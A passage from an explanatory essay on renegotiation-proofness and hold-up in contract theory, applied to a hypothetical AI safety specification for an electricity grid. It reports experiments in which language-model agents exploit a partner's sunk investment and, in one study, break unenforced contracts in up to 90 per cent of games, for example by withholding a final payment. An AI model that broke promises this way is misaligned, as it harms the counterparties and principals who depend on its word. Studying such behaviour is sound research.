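Weak renegotiation-proofness is easy to satisfy. A plan in which two countries violate every year, whatever has happened before, also satisfies it, because the plan has no better continuation to return to. Farrell and Maskin therefore define a stronger version, in which no continuation may be worse for everyone than some other weakly renegotiation-proof plan. In some games, including their example of price competition between very patient firms, no plan meets this standard.

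Other economists have defined renegotiation-proofness differently. Farrell and Maskin report that Pearce, in 1987, allowed a plan to contain punishments that hurt everyone, provided that the players could not switch to another plan whose worst outcome was better for all of them. Under his definition, very patient players lose almost nothing to renegotiation. DeMarzo, in 1988, assumed that any player could always insist on returning to the original agreement. Either side can then revoke a deal to skip a punishment, so such deals have little effect and far more cooperation survives. Strulovici (2017), in *Contract Negotiation and Screening with Persistent Information*, raises conceptual doubts about using renegotiation-proof contracts as a substitute for modeling the negotiations.

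These definitions rest on different assumptions about how people behave in negotiations, and mathematics alone can't settle which are right. The laboratory evidence was also inconclusive when Heitzig and colleagues reviewed it in 2011. One experiment suggested that cooperation needs credible threats, while others found cooperation without them. For the grid, the parties could at least state whether one party alone may cancel a waiver and restore the original specification, which is the point on which DeMarzo's approach differs.

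Most of these models also let the parties renegotiate instantly and at no cost. Real talks take time, so even a wasteful penalty can deter violations. The twenty-day shutdown costs the operator 1 a day. If it starts automatically and the authority needs six days to approve a waiver, the operator loses 6, more than the 5 it gained from the violation. Timing also matters in *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (2025), where players can renegotiate at the start of each period but find it too costly to back down once they have committed.

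Robert Evans showed in *Econometrica* in 2012 that if sending a message under the contract costs the parties even a little, renegotiation hardly restricts the efficient outcomes they can reach, because the messages can serve as punishments. Brennan and Watson (2013), in *The Renegotiation-Proofness Principle and Costly Renegotiation*, treat the cost of renegotiating as part of the contracting problem, for parties who know the facts but can't prove them to a court.

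The authority could therefore make the shutdown credible by requiring a public hearing before any waiver. But the hearing would also delay a change that everyone needs. If the verifier rejected a safe controller because of an error in the storm model, nobody would have broken a rule, but the operator would lose 1 and the authority 0.4 for every day they waited for the hearing.

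## Which contract terms protect an investment when they can be reopened?

A penalty for breaking a rule survives renegotiation if someone with a say would rather collect it than waive it. An investment is harder to protect because the investor itself often agrees to the change. It can't recover the money it has spent, so it would rather sell at a worse price than not sell at all.

*Can contracts solve the hold-up problem?* (Hoppe and Schmitz, 2011) compares several contracts in one small game, and *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) solves that game for each contract. A seller can spend 8 on adapting a unit to one buyer, which raises its value to that buyer from 10 to 22. The adapted unit is worth nothing to anyone else. Adapting it leaves the two parties 4 better off together. Both can see whether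 the seller has adapted the unit, but no court can establish it, so the contract can't make the price depend on it. On the grid, the seller could be the developer, the buyer the operator, and the adaptation a better model of local storms.

Economists solve such a game by backward induction. They start with the last move, work out what a party that cares only about its own payoff would do there, and then move back one step at a time.

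Without a contract, the buyer names a price after the seller has decided whether to adapt. The seller can no longer change whether it spent the 8, so it accepts any price above zero. Whatever the unit is worth, the buyer therefore offers 0, or 1 if it thinks the seller would refuse 0. Adapting would cost the seller 8 without raising the price, so it doesn't adapt.

A fixed price of 15 is worse, because it prevents any trade. The sale is automatic, so the seller receives 15 whether or not it adapts the unit, and it skips the adaptation to save the cost of 8. The buyer would then pay 15 for a unit worth 10. It foresees this and refuses to sign.

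Under an option, the buyer may purchase at 15 after seeing the unit, and if the buyer declines, no sale can ever take place. The buyer pays 15 for a unit worth 22 but not for one worth 10. The seller earns 15 − 8 = 7 if it adapts and nothing if it doesn't, so it adapts.

Now suppose the buyer may let the option lapse and make a new offer. Exercising the option on an adapted unit would give the buyer 22 − 15 = 7. Letting it lapse and offering 1 would give the buyer 22 − 1 = 21, and the seller would accept because it would otherwise get nothing. A seller that expects this doesn't adapt. The right to make a second offer therefore removes the whole benefit of the option for parties who maximize their payoffs, though human subjects do not always play this way.

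| Contract | Does the seller adapt? | Seller's payoff | Buyer's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Fixed price of 15 | No, the buyer refuses to sign | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Option at 15, no second offer | Yes | 7 | 7 | 14 |
| Option at 15, second offer allowed | No | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The buyer does worse under the binding option than without a contract, so it might not want the option. The seller could solve this by paying the buyer 5 in advance, which would leave the two with 2 and 12 instead of 0 and 10.

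The outcome is the same if the buyer and seller split the value evenly instead of the buyer having all the bargaining power. The seller then receives 11 for an adapted unit and 5 for an ordinary one, so adapting brings in an extra 6 but costs 8. The reopenable option doesn't help here either, since the buyer would rather negotiate a price of 11 than pay 15.

### Designing how the talks will run

If the parties can't prevent renegotiation, they may be able to decide in advance who will have more bargaining power in it. Suppose the seller names the final price in the game above. It can charge 22 for an adapted unit and 10 for an ordinary one, so it earns 14 by adapting and 10 by not adapting. The buyer gains nothing from the sale, so it would want an advance payment of, say, 12, which again leaves the seller with 2 and the buyer with 12.

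Dewatripont, Rey and Aghion (1994), in *Renegotiation Design with Unverifiable Information*, showed how ordinary contract terms can produce this effect. The contract needs to set a default that applies if talks break down and give one side all the bargaining power. A specific-performance clause, which lets a party ask a court to enforce the contract as written, can supply the default. A penalty for delay or a deposit returned without interest can shift the bargaining power. If the operator has deposited 1,000 units and interest is 1 per cent a month, each month of talks costs it 10 units in lost interest, so it will accept a poor offer to end them.

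The method can work even when both sides invest, provided each investment improves the investor's own position. The side with the bargaining power keeps everything its investment adds. The other side receives its default payoff, so the parties have to choose a default that makes investing worthwhile for that side.

Schmitz (2001) raises an objection to such designs in *The Hold-Up Problem and Incomplete Contracts*, a survey of this literature. A take-it-or-leave-it offer gives a party power only if the other side's refusal ends the deal. But a refusal would waste the gains from trade, so both sides would then want to keep negotiating. If they can commit to walking away at that point, it is unclear why they couldn't commit to the original contract. The deposit is less open to this objection because it makes delay expensive without requiring anyone to walk away, although the parties could still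 agree to return it early.

### Options and breach remedies

Nöldeke and Schmidt (1995), in *Option Contracts and Renegotiation*, took the bargaining procedure as given and found that a simple option contract can still protect investment. The seller has the option to deliver or not, and the payment depends on which it chooses. They assume that a court can verify delivery. Hart and Moore (1988) studied the same situation but assumed that courts could not enforce delivery, and their finding that two investing parties invest inefficiently depends on that assumption.

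An invented example shows how a seller's option protects an investment. Suppose the developer can spend 8 to cut its cost of running the controller from 14 to 2, and the controller is worth 22 to the operator either way. The option lets the developer deliver at a price of 15. It earns 15 − 2 − 8 = 5 if it invests and 15 − 14 = 1 if it doesn't. The operator may try to reopen the price after the investment, but the developer can refuse, deliver and collect the 15. If delivery would sometimes be wasteful, the parties need a lower price, because otherwise the developer would invest too much.

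The same right would be useless to the seller in the first game, because the seller could deliver an ordinary unit and collect 15 without spending anything.

Edlin and Reichelstein (1996), in *Holdups, Standard Breach Remedies, and Optimal Investment*, asked whether an ordinary fixed-price contract, enforced by an ordinary court, can protect an investment. In their model, the parties agree on a quantity, the seller invests to lower its costs, and then both learn how much trade is worthwhile and renegotiate. Protecting the investment depends on choosing the right quantity in the original contract.

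Suppose the developer can invest to cut the controller's running cost by 1 unit in every district it serves. The operator will need it in either 50 or 150 districts, with equal probability, so the investment saves 100 on average. Without a contract, an even split of the savings would leave the developer with an average of 50. The parties instead sign a contract for 100 districts.

If the operator needs 150 districts, the developer keeps the full saving on the first 100 but has to bargain over the other 50 and keeps only half the saving on those, so it gets 125 of the 150. Edlin and Reichelstein call the missing 25 a hold-up tax. If the operator needs only 50 districts, the developer can still insist on serving 100. The investment has made serving them cheaper, so the operator has to pay more to be released from the contract. The developer gains 75 although the real saving is only 50, and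 the extra 25 is a breach subsidy. On average the developer gains 100, which is what the investment is worth to the two parties together.

The same contract works for any constant division of the gains. If the developer gets 80 per cent of whatever the parties bargain over, the figures are 140 and 60, and the average is still 100. This is useful when nobody knows who will be stronger in five years. The contract protects the incentive to invest, but it doesn't stop the stronger party from taking more of the remaining surplus.

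These figures assume that the court enforces the contract as written. Courts more often award expectation damages, which let a party break the contract if it pays the other party what that party would have earned from performance. In the example, the developer would keep the full saving on 100 districts even when the operator needs 50. It would invest too much unless the parties contracted for about 83 districts, and the right number would now depend on bargaining power. Damages also work badly when both sides invest, because the side that breaks the contract gets no subsidy. Enforcing the contract as written can give both sides the right incentives under some further conditions, and the court needs to observe only delivery and payment.

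### When the investment helps the other side

In the last two examples, the developer's investment reduced its own costs. A cooperative investment instead benefits the other party. Che and Hausch (1999), in *Cooperative Investments and the Value of Contracting*, found that a contract has no value if the investment is purely cooperative and the parties can't commit not to renegotiate.

The first game shows why, if the parties split evenly whatever they bargain over. Without a contract, adapting raises the seller's revenue by 6, from 5 to 11. If a contract guarantees the sale of half the unit for 7.5, the seller receives that sum whether or not it adapts. The parties bargain only over the other half, which is worth 5 if the seller doesn't adapt and 11 if it does. The seller gets half of that value, so adapting raises its revenue by only 3. If the contract covers the whole unit, adapting doesn't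 raise its revenue at all. A seller that could adapt for 5 instead of 8 would do so without a contract, but not under either of these contracts.

When the sale is guaranteed, the seller's investment improves the buyer's fallback, which weakens the seller's position in renegotiation. Schmitz reports that no contract, however complex, leads to efficient investment if the parties divide the gains by the Nash bargaining solution. But if the bargaining procedure gives all the gains from renegotiation to one side, Nöldeke and Schmidt's option can protect a cooperative investment by a single party.

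Later work found other exceptions. *Contract Damages and Cooperative Investments* (1999) compares rules for damages and finds one that achieves the efficient outcome if renegotiation is possible. Vercammen's *Cooperative Investment and the Value of Contracting with Transaction Costs* identifies conditions under which contracts regain their value.

*Simple Efficient Contracts in Complex Environments* proposes that one party set the terms of trade and the other hold a non-expiring option to accept them. When talks can go on indefinitely, this contract allows several outcomes, each stable once both sides expect it. The parties can expect a good outcome for the investor if it has invested and a bad one if it hasn't. This makes efficient investment possible but doesn't guarantee it, because the parties might settle into the wrong expectations.

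Complexity can also make a contract nearly worthless, even for protecting investments that lower the investor's own costs. *Complexity and Renegotiation* (Segal, 1999) models parties who know that only one of *n* possible trades will be efficient, but not which one. If they can't rule out renegotiation, their best contract does hardly better than no contract as *n* grows.

A contract that names one version of the product illustrates part of the reason. If there are two equally likely versions, the contract names the right one half the time, but if there are a hundred, it does so only 1% of the time. The rest of the time, the parties bargain from a fallback that does little to reward the investment. Segal's result also covers contracts under which the parties report afterwards which version they need.

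### The dispute over undescribed events

Contracts that ask the parties to report what has happened are central to a long argument about incomplete contracts. In a simple one that Schmitz describes, the buyer and the seller separately tell a court what the unit is worth after the investment has been made. If their reports match, they trade at that price. Otherwise, they don't trade. When each expects the other to tell the truth, neither gains by lying. A seller that has adapted its unit receives 22 and keeps 14 after its costs.

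This arrangement fails if the contract can be renegotiated, because the buyer then gains by lying. If the buyer reports a value of 10 for a unit worth 22, the contract forbids the trade, but both sides would still gain from trading. They renegotiate, and if they split the gain evenly, the buyer pays 11 instead of the 22 it would have paid if it had told the truth.

In *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, Maskin and Tirole (1999) used more elaborate contracts of this kind to argue that people who can forecast their payoffs can write a contract about payoffs and fill in the physical details later. Economists had often explained gaps in contracts by saying that the parties can't foresee or describe everything that might happen, while assuming that the same parties could calculate their expected earnings.

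One party announces which actions are now possible and what each would be worth to both sides. The other may challenge any part of the announcement. To dispute a stated value, the challenger offers the announcer a choice between the action and a sum of money, and the choice reveals whether the stated value was true. The announcer pays a large fine if the challenge succeeds, and the challenger pays an even larger one if it fails. In equilibrium, the announcer tells the truth and neither party pays anything.

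Maskin and Tirole's theorem has a limit that matters for safety: the contract can't reward a party for something unforeseen that affects nobody's payoff once it has happened. They imagine a widget that turns out blue if its maker has worked hard and red if not, although nobody cares about the colour. Parties who foresee this can agree to pay more for blue widgets. If they don't, they can't recover the information later by asking each other, because the colour doesn't change either side's incentives when they answer. On the grid, an unexpected pattern in a test log might show how carefully the engineers had worked, but a contract that didn't mention the pattern couldn't use it to reward them.

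The fines create a problem when the parties can renegotiate. In the basic version, a challenger that fails pays its fine to a third party. Both sides would rather keep the money, so they would write a new contract that splits it between them. The announcer might then make a valid challenge fail on purpose to get its share.

Maskin and Tirole's solution is to replace the fine with a gamble between the two parties. Suppose a failed challenger either pays the announcer 300 or receives 200 from it, with equal probability. The challenger loses 50 on average and also dislikes the risk, which can deter false challenges. The announcer gains 50 on average, but if it dislikes the risk enough, the gamble is worth nothing to it and it has no reason to sabotage the challenge. This works even if the parties are only slightly averse to risk, provided that there is no limit on what they can be made to pay.

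Maskin and Tirole also doubted that rational parties need to allow renegotiation at all. A contract could require anyone who proposes changing it to pay the other party a large fine, so the other party would gain by reporting the proposal. They credit Oliver Hart with the objection that the parties could get round such a clause by trading through a middleman, with whom each signs a separate first contract.

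Hart and Moore replied in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999) with a model meant to put the theory on firmer ground. According to Schmitz's summary, they and Segal argue that these elaborate contracts can be worthless even if the parties can describe every contingency perfectly, because the parties can't rule out renegotiation. Hart and Moore's explanation therefore rests on the parties' inability to commit to the contract, rather than on their inability to describe contingencies.

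Maskin and Tirole accept that renegotiation is common and important in practice, and say that economists lack a good account of why rational parties permit it. Hart and Moore's view seems to fit the grid better. The gamble needs very large stakes, and a public authority could hardly bet its budget on a dispute over storm data. The parties would also have to forecast what unforeseen failures would cost them, which is especially hard with a new kind of AI system.

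### Clauses for a safety specification

None of these economists wrote about AI specifications, so translating their terms into clauses for the grid agreement is an inference.

The parties could keep the bound of 1 in 10,000 in force until all of them have signed a new one, but someone still has to pay for the backup during the talks. If the operator pays 20 units for it, the operator's share of the 100 units falls from 50 to 40, as with the dismantled control room. If the developer pays instead, the operator gets 60. The clause that assigns this cost therefore shifts 20 units between them without changing the bound.

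A default that fixes the storm model as well as the fees would stop the authority from acting on new evidence, as a stabilisation clause would. The parties could instead let the authority order a switch to the backup at once, while the fees stay as agreed until everyone consents to new ones. The authority could then act on the evidence without giving either company an opening to demand a better price.

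Requiring unanimous consent to amendments protects a party from changes imposed on it. The other two parties couldn't make the developer's certificate worthless by voting for a stricter bound. But unanimity does little to prevent hold-up, since the seller in the first game also consents to the price of 1. The clause would protect the investor better if a new price also needed approval from someone who gains nothing from it.

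Vetoes can also weaken the incentive to invest. In the standard theory of ownership that Schmitz surveys, two parties should never share an asset in a way that lets each block its use. Giving one of them sole control makes that party more willing to invest and the other no less willing. Schmitz and Rosenkranz found an exception for joint research, where a company might share its know-how only if it can stop its partner from using it on its own. Similarly, a developer might be more willing to disclose near misses if the other parties couldn't use them to rewrite the specification without its consent. On a grid, the authority would still need to be able to act on a near miss immediately.

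The parties could also agree on prices for changing the bound. The authority might have the right to buy a stricter bound of 1 in 20,000 for 15 units, which would cover the 8 units that retraining and proof cost. If the authority could wait until the developer had done the work and then offer less, this would again be the reopenable option. A law, or possibly software, would have to rule out the lower offer. A published tariff that applies to every developer might come close to ruling it out, because the authority could not easily cut the price for one of them.

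A price for loosening the bound needs to be set more carefully, because the developer will always pay it if meeting the bound costs more. For example, it would pay 6 for a looser bound rather than spend 8 on retraining to meet 1 in 10,000. The price should reflect the harm to households, and the money should go towards protecting them, for instance by paying for reserve power plants.

### Assumptions that safety investments may violate

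The results that favour simple contracts mostly concern investments that lower the investor's own costs. Much safety work is cooperative, meaning that it benefits others, as in Hausch and Che's case. It may be even harder to protect by contract than the investments they study, because their buyer takes part in the renegotiation and the households that benefit from safety work do not. A licensing body may also be unable to make or accept the advance payments that several of these contracts require.

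Most of the models assume that both parties know the unit's value once the investment is made, but the operator may not know whether a storm model is accurate until a severe storm occurs. According to Schmitz, when the investment is cooperative and the buyer has private information, even parties who can fully commit themselves may be unable to reach the efficient outcome. Segal's result is another reason for caution, because new weather data, new equipment or a new kind of failure could each require a different change to the specification.

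The seller in the first game is vulnerable because no court can establish whether it has adapted the unit. Formal verification can solve this problem if the investment produces a certificate that anyone can check. The contract can then require the buyer to pay 15 on receiving the certificate and nothing otherwise. The seller earns 7 by doing the work, and it has no reason to accept a lower price later because a court would enforce the original one.

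The developer could obtain this protection for a certificate that proves a bound of 1 in 20,000 on a named storm model, but for making the storm model more accurate only if the parties also found a test of accuracy that a court could apply. They might test the model against later storms, although severe storms are so rare that the result could take decades.

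## Do people and AI agents behave as hold-up theory predicts?

People invest more often than hold-up theory predicts. Hoppe and Schmitz had 960 participants play the adaptation game from the previous section and several variants of it. The seller could spend €8 to raise a unit's value to the buyer from €10 to €22. Each pair played once, under one of the contracts below.

| Contract | Does theory predict investment? | Pairs in which the seller invested |
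|---|---|---|
| None | No | 22 of 53 (41.5%) |
| Fixed price of 15 | No | 15 of 64 (23.4%) |
| Option at 15, no second offer | Yes | 50 of 55 (90.9%) |
| Option at 15, second offer allowed | No | 43 of 64 (67.2%) |

These counts, which Yao and colleagues reproduce, include pairs in which someone refused to take part or to sign. The last result is surprising because, in theory, an option that can be reopened protects the seller no better than no contract, yet investment was about 26 percentage points higher with the option.

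Fairness can explain why some sellers invested without a contract, since they may have expected a decent price. It doesn't easily explain why the two cases differed, because the buyer is equally free to set the price in both, and a buyer that cares about the seller's payoff should pay the same. Hoppe and Schmitz suggest that the contract changed what people regarded as a fair price.

The option doesn't need every buyer to respect it. Suppose that fair buyers pay 15 for an adapted unit, that all other buyers offer 1 for it, and that nobody pays more than 1 for an ordinary unit. If a share *p* of buyers are fair, the seller gains by adapting when

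15*p* + (1 − *p*) − 8 ≥ 1

which means that *p* must be at least 4/7, or about 57 per cent.

### Contracts as reference points

Hart and Moore proposed in 2008 that people treat a contract as a reference point for what they are entitled to. They compare what they get with the other outcomes the contract allows, and think much less about outcomes it rules out. A party that gets less than it hoped for feels aggrieved and "shades", doing its work badly in ways a court can't punish. A single fixed price leaves little room for disappointment. A flexible contract can adapt to events, but it gives the parties more to resent.

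Fehr, Hart and Zehnder (2011), in *Contracts as Reference Points*, tested this idea with 328 participants. A buyer chose a rigid or a flexible contract, and two sellers competed for it in an auction. The product had an 80 per cent chance of costing the seller 20, and otherwise cost 80. In a rigid contract, the auction fixed the price, which was always below 80, so the parties didn't trade when the cost was 80. In a flexible contract, the auction fixed only a minimum price, and the buyer chose the final price, up to 140, after both had seen the cost.

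The seller then supplied either normal quality, worth 140 to the buyer, or low quality, worth 100. Low quality cost the seller 5 more, so a seller interested only in money would never choose it. Buyers should therefore have preferred the flexible contract, which allowed trade whatever the seller's cost.

| | Rigid contract | Flexible contract |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's average profit if everyone is selfish | 86 | 93 |
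| Buyer's actual average profit | 77.9 | 68.9 |
| Average price when the cost was low | 40.7 | 51.1 |
| Normal quality when the cost was low | 94% | 75% |

Sellers with flexible contracts received higher prices and still spoiled their work more often. The reference-point theory can explain this, because a seller who received 51 knew that the buyer could have paid 140. A simple dislike of unequal payoffs can't, because sellers got a smaller share under rigid contracts than under flexible ones.

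Two variations support this reading. When Fehr and colleagues lowered the maximum price from 140 to 95, the share of normal quality in high-cost cases rose from 70 to 95 per cent, even though sellers received slightly less. When they replaced the auction with a random draw from the same prices, normal quality in rigid contracts fell from 94 to 84 per cent. People seem to accept a low price more readily when competition set it.

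The size of the effect is less certain. *To Choose or Not to Choose* (Erlei and Reinhold, 2012) repeated the experiment and again found reference-point effects, but the shading differed substantially. In Fehr and colleagues' experiment, buyers chose prices within a contract and never renegotiated the contract itself, so the results make Hoppe and Schmitz's explanation more plausible but don't test it directly.

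Applied to the grid, the theory suggests that a licence fee set by competitive tender would cause less resentment than one set in private talks. It also suggests that leaving the bound open is risky. If the authority could later choose any bound between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 20,000, the developer might feel cheated by a choice near the stricter end. It could then check the storm model less carefully, which no court could easily detect.

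### The same game between AI agents

In October 2026 Yao and colleagues reported an experiment in which two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, played the adaptation game against each other. Each agent received the rules, all the payoffs and an instruction to maximise its own company's profit. It saw the other agent's moves but not its reasoning. Each of the 96 scenarios described a different purchase, such as a water treatment unit adapted to one aquarium. Three pairings of the models played each scenario once under each of the four contracts and once in a fifth version, which had no contract but mentioned 15 as a commonly quoted price, for a total of 1,440 games.

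The agents invested exactly where theory predicts. Sellers adapted in all 288 games with the firm option, and in none of the 864 games with no contract, a reference price or a renegotiable option. One seller, offered the renegotiable option, wrote: "Adapting would cost 8 with no revenue gain, so I don't adapt." In the remaining 288 games, every buyer refused to sign the fixed-price contract.

No seller adapted under the renegotiable option, so the researchers couldn't tell from those games whether the sellers were right to expect so little. They told separate buyer agents that the seller had already adapted the unit. None used the option or offered more than 1 for a unit worth 22. Even with all amounts tripled, the buyers offered at most 1 for a unit worth 66. A seller that trusted them would have lost nearly all of its 8.

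Yao and colleagues tested whether the instruction to maximise profit caused this behaviour by running another 1,152 games, half of them without it. Removing the instruction made no difference to investment. But the agents were still acting for a company in sales or procurement, so the result is only weak evidence about agents with broader aims.

The models might also have been repeating the textbook answer that a firm option protects investment. To test this, Yao and colleagues changed the numbers so that the textbook answer was wrong. In one example, the option price was 10, and the unit was worth 14 to the buyer without adaptation and 42 with it. The buyer would pay 10 either way, so adapting only added to the seller's costs. No seller adapted in the 48 games of this kind, so the agents were evidently not just following a rule to adapt whenever the option price covered the cost.

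In a second kind of changed game, a seller that adapted would secure a sale but lose money on it. For example, with an option price of 21 and a cost of 30, it would lose 9. No seller adapted in these games either, but only nine games reached that decision, all with Claude Opus 5.5 as the seller. GPT-6.1 Sol always declined to sign as a seller, which was also sensible, so these games provide no evidence of what it would have done after signing.

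The parties in the study met once, had few possible moves and knew every payoff, whereas a grid operator would deal with its developer for years and could only estimate what a better storm model is worth. Only two models played the contract games, and GPT-6.1 Sol took part in all of them. The human figures come from another laboratory, with its own participants, incentives and procedures. These differences could explain some of the gap between 67 per cent and zero, but probably not all of it.

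Less capable models may not play as precisely. In a related task, an agent invested and then named the price itself to a simple program acting as the seller. The two larger models always made the best choice. A smaller one, GPT-5.6 Luna, lost on average 89 of the 137 it could have earned, mostly by offering the program far more than necessary.

### Do agents keep the contracts they sign?

Hold-up is legal if the contract allows a new offer, but an agent might still respect terms it has promised to carry out. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja and Zimmermann, 2026) studied whether Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol do so. A customer and a supplier had an 11-week catering contract in which payments alternated with deliveries, and no court enforced it. Each agent's partner was a program that kept to the contract until the agent broke it.

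Against this cooperative partner, the agents broke the contract in 16 to 90 per cent of games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate as a customer, typically by withholding the last payment after receiving all the goods. It earned 366 on average, against 344 for a customer programmed to comply. The agents also broke contracts that were easy to fulfil, so difficulty doesn't explain the breaches. Because the parties couldn't renegotiate, this was breach and not hold-up in the strict sense, but as in hold-up, the customer took advantage of a cost its partner had already paid.

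Instructions made a large difference here. When Sajja and Zimmermann told agents not to break the contract first, or that they would deal with the same partner again, the rates fell to between 2.8 and 13.1 per cent. The agents also earned less. Yao and colleagues saw no change in their games when they removed an instruction to seek profit, but adding an instruction to keep promises might well have changed the results. A seller would still need a way to know that the buyer's agent had such an instruction.

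Enforcement can replace some of this trust. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had six older models play a board game against copies of themselves. Each player needed coloured chips to cross the board and could promise to pay for the other's later moves. Without a contract, the players broke 32 per cent of these promises on average, with rates from 1 to 94 per cent across the models.

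When the players could negotiate a contract that software carried out automatically, their joint score rose from 77 to 89 per cent of the maximum. On boards where one player could finish alone and the other needed help, the weaker player's score rose by 68 per cent, while the stronger player's didn't change significantly. The stronger players often agreed to balanced terms and did not use their better alternative, contrary to what bargaining theory would predict.

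Contracts in ordinary language worked less well than software contracts, even though another model interpreted them and enforced the agreed transfers. On boards where each player needed the other, both finished in 46 per cent of games with an ordinary-language contract, 61 per cent with no contract and 79 per cent with a software contract. Wyse and colleagues found that players with an ordinary-language contract tended to think it covered everything they needed, so they made too few additional trades. The game had no renegotiation stage, so it doesn't show whether the players would have agreed to cancel a software contract.

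### Bargaining that departs from the theory

Agents deviate further from the theoretical solution when they lack information. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), Liang and Xu examined 9,840 negotiations over a supply contract in which only the buyer knew how strong demand was. The agents reached agreement in 98.9 per cent of cases, but took about three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical solution. With delay costs included, the extra rounds wasted 21 to 34 per cent of the possible surplus. The least capable models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, while the most capable models never did.

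The division of the surplus depended partly on which company made the model. When models negotiated with copies of themselves, the buyer received about 40 per cent of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50 per cent with Google's and 70 per cent with Alibaba's. The discount factors in the prompts affected the division much more. Liang and Xu point out that a company can give its agent a different discount factor from its own, so it can partly choose how patient the agent is.

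In the alternating-offers model, this setting could greatly increase a party's share. If both sides have a discount factor of 0.9, the party that makes the first offer gets about 53 of 100. If that party's discount factor is 0.99 and the other's is still 0.9, it gets about 92, but only if the other side believes the higher figure. Liang and Xu's prompts gave both agents the figures as facts, while a real operator might dismiss a developer's claim to unlimited patience as a bluff.

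Hold-up can also discourage investment in the agents themselves. In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) model a user, the provider of an AI agent and an online platform on which the agent acts through the user's account. If the platform may block automated access at will, it can demand better terms after the user and provider have spent money adapting the agent. The user and provider foresee this and invest too little. An unconditional right for the user to send an agent reduces this danger, but the provider may then neglect security risks that fall on others.

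Zhang and Xu propose certification as a compromise, under which the platform must admit any agent that passes an agreed test and may refuse all others. The paper offers a theory and illustrative simulations, but no evidence about how platforms behave. Certification resembles a licence that the authority must grant to any controller that passes verification. Such a rule would protect the developer's investment only as well as the test captures the danger.

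### When agents negotiate over a specification

None of these experiments concerns a safety specification, so what follows is inference. Companies could soon let AI agents negotiate licence fees, the price of a new certificate or payments for a stricter bound. An agreement that works between people might fail between agents, even with the same wording, because part of its protection came from people's reluctance to offer 1 when 15 appears in the contract.

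This could happen before agents handle most negotiations. In the earlier calculation, at least four in seven buyers had to be fair for adapting to pay. If AI agents that offer 1 handled more than three in seven purchases, and sellers couldn't tell which ones, adapting would no longer pay even if every human buyer were fair.

Agents might also have an advantage under flexible contracts. If they don't resent a price below the best one the contract allows, they may not shade, and these contracts would lose the drawback that Fehr and colleagues found. Flexible contracts would then suit a specification that has to change with new storm data. Yao and colleagues' games didn't test this, because their agents had no opportunity to shade.

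The grid parties would be safer assuming that an agent will use every option the contract allows. If the authority has the right to buy a stricter bound at an agreed price, but the rules let it offer less once the developer has done the work, a human official might still pay the agreed price. An agent instructed to save public money might offer almost nothing. A developer dealing with an agent therefore has more reason to insist on a clause that rules out the lower offer.

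## Why does a fair bargain look different once beliefs change?

A party may want to reopen an agreement because it has learned how an uncertain event turned out, even though nobody has gained leverage or acted in bad faith. The Nash bargaining solution can give one division before the event and another afterwards, and both have some claim to be fair.

Suppose the grid controller has a cheap mode, which benefits the developer, and a cautious mode, which benefits the public authority. Both modes meet the agreed bound, so the parties only have to decide how to divide the hours between the two modes. The next decade is equally likely to be calm or stormy. In a calm decade, the cheap mode saves a lot of money and the cautious mode adds little. In a stormy decade, the cheap mode saves little because the grid needs expensive reserves anyway, while the cautious mode prevents a lot of damage. The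 invented figures below are gains over having no agreement.

| Decade | Developer's gain if the cheap mode always runs | Authority's gain if the cautious mode always runs |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | 10 | 2 |
| Stormy | 2 | 10 |

If *u₁* is the developer's gain and *u₂* the authority's, then in a calm decade they can reach any pair that satisfies

*u₁*/10 + *u₂*/2 ≤ 1

In a stormy decade the 10 and the 2 change places.

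If the parties bargain after learning whether the decade is calm or stormy, the Nash solution gives each mode half the hours. The developer gains 5 in a calm decade and 1 in a stormy one, and the authority gains 1 in a calm decade and 5 in a stormy one, so each averages 3.

If the parties bargain before they know whether the decade will be calm or stormy, they can agree to run the cheap mode throughout a calm decade and the cautious mode throughout a stormy one. One party will then get 10 and the other nothing, but when they bargain, each expects 5. The Nash solution selects this plan because the product of the expected gains, 25, is the highest possible. The figures are utilities, which already account for each party's dislike of risk, so neither has a reason to prefer a steadier payoff of 3.

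Suppose the decade turns out calm. The authority has 0 and would get 1 from a fresh bargain, and it can fairly point out that the Nash solution supports its request. The developer can reply that the authority accepted the plan when it had an even chance of getting 10. Both are applying the Nash solution, but the developer applies it as of the original agreement and the authority applies it after the calm decade.

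Who prevails depends on the agreement's amendment rule. The outcome (10, 0) is Pareto efficient, so any change that helps the authority hurts the developer. If changes need mutual consent, the plan stands and is in that sense renegotiation-proof. A clause that requires a fresh bargain every ten years would take 5 from the developer and give the authority only 1. A right to leave could have the same effect, because the authority would lose nothing by leaving and the developer would lose 10. If the parties expect a fresh bargain, each can count on only 3 from the start.

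Software could introduce a renegotiation clause by accident. A program that recomputes the bargaining solution whenever someone updates the world model would produce a new bargain each time, whether or not the parties wanted one. To prevent this, the program would have to store the original plan for every decade and carry it out.

### Fixed weights and their price

The economist Roger Myerson (1981) proved in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems* that a linear rule that always selects a Pareto optimal outcome must be utilitarian, meaning that it maximises a weighted sum of the parties' utilities. A linear rule avoids the timing effect because choosing before the uncertainty resolves gives each party exactly the average of what it would get from choosing afterwards.

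A weighted sum recommends the same plan before and after beliefs change because its expected value is the average of its values in the two decades. Maximizing the sum in each decade therefore also maximizes the average. With equal weights, the rule compares 10 with 2 in a calm decade and selects the cheap mode, and in a stormy decade it selects the cautious mode.

The Nash solution changes with beliefs because the weight on each party changes. The outcome it selects also maximises a weighted sum of the parties' gains, in which each party's weight is 1 divided by its gain. In a calm decade the developer gains 5 and the authority gains 1, so the authority counts five times as much as the developer, and in a stormy decade the reverse is true. Before anyone knows which decade it will be, the expected gains are equal, so the weights are too. A fresh bargain therefore favours whichever party has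 become harder to help. That may be a reasonable idea of fairness, but it is hard to combine with a plan whose benefit comes from helping each party when that is easy.

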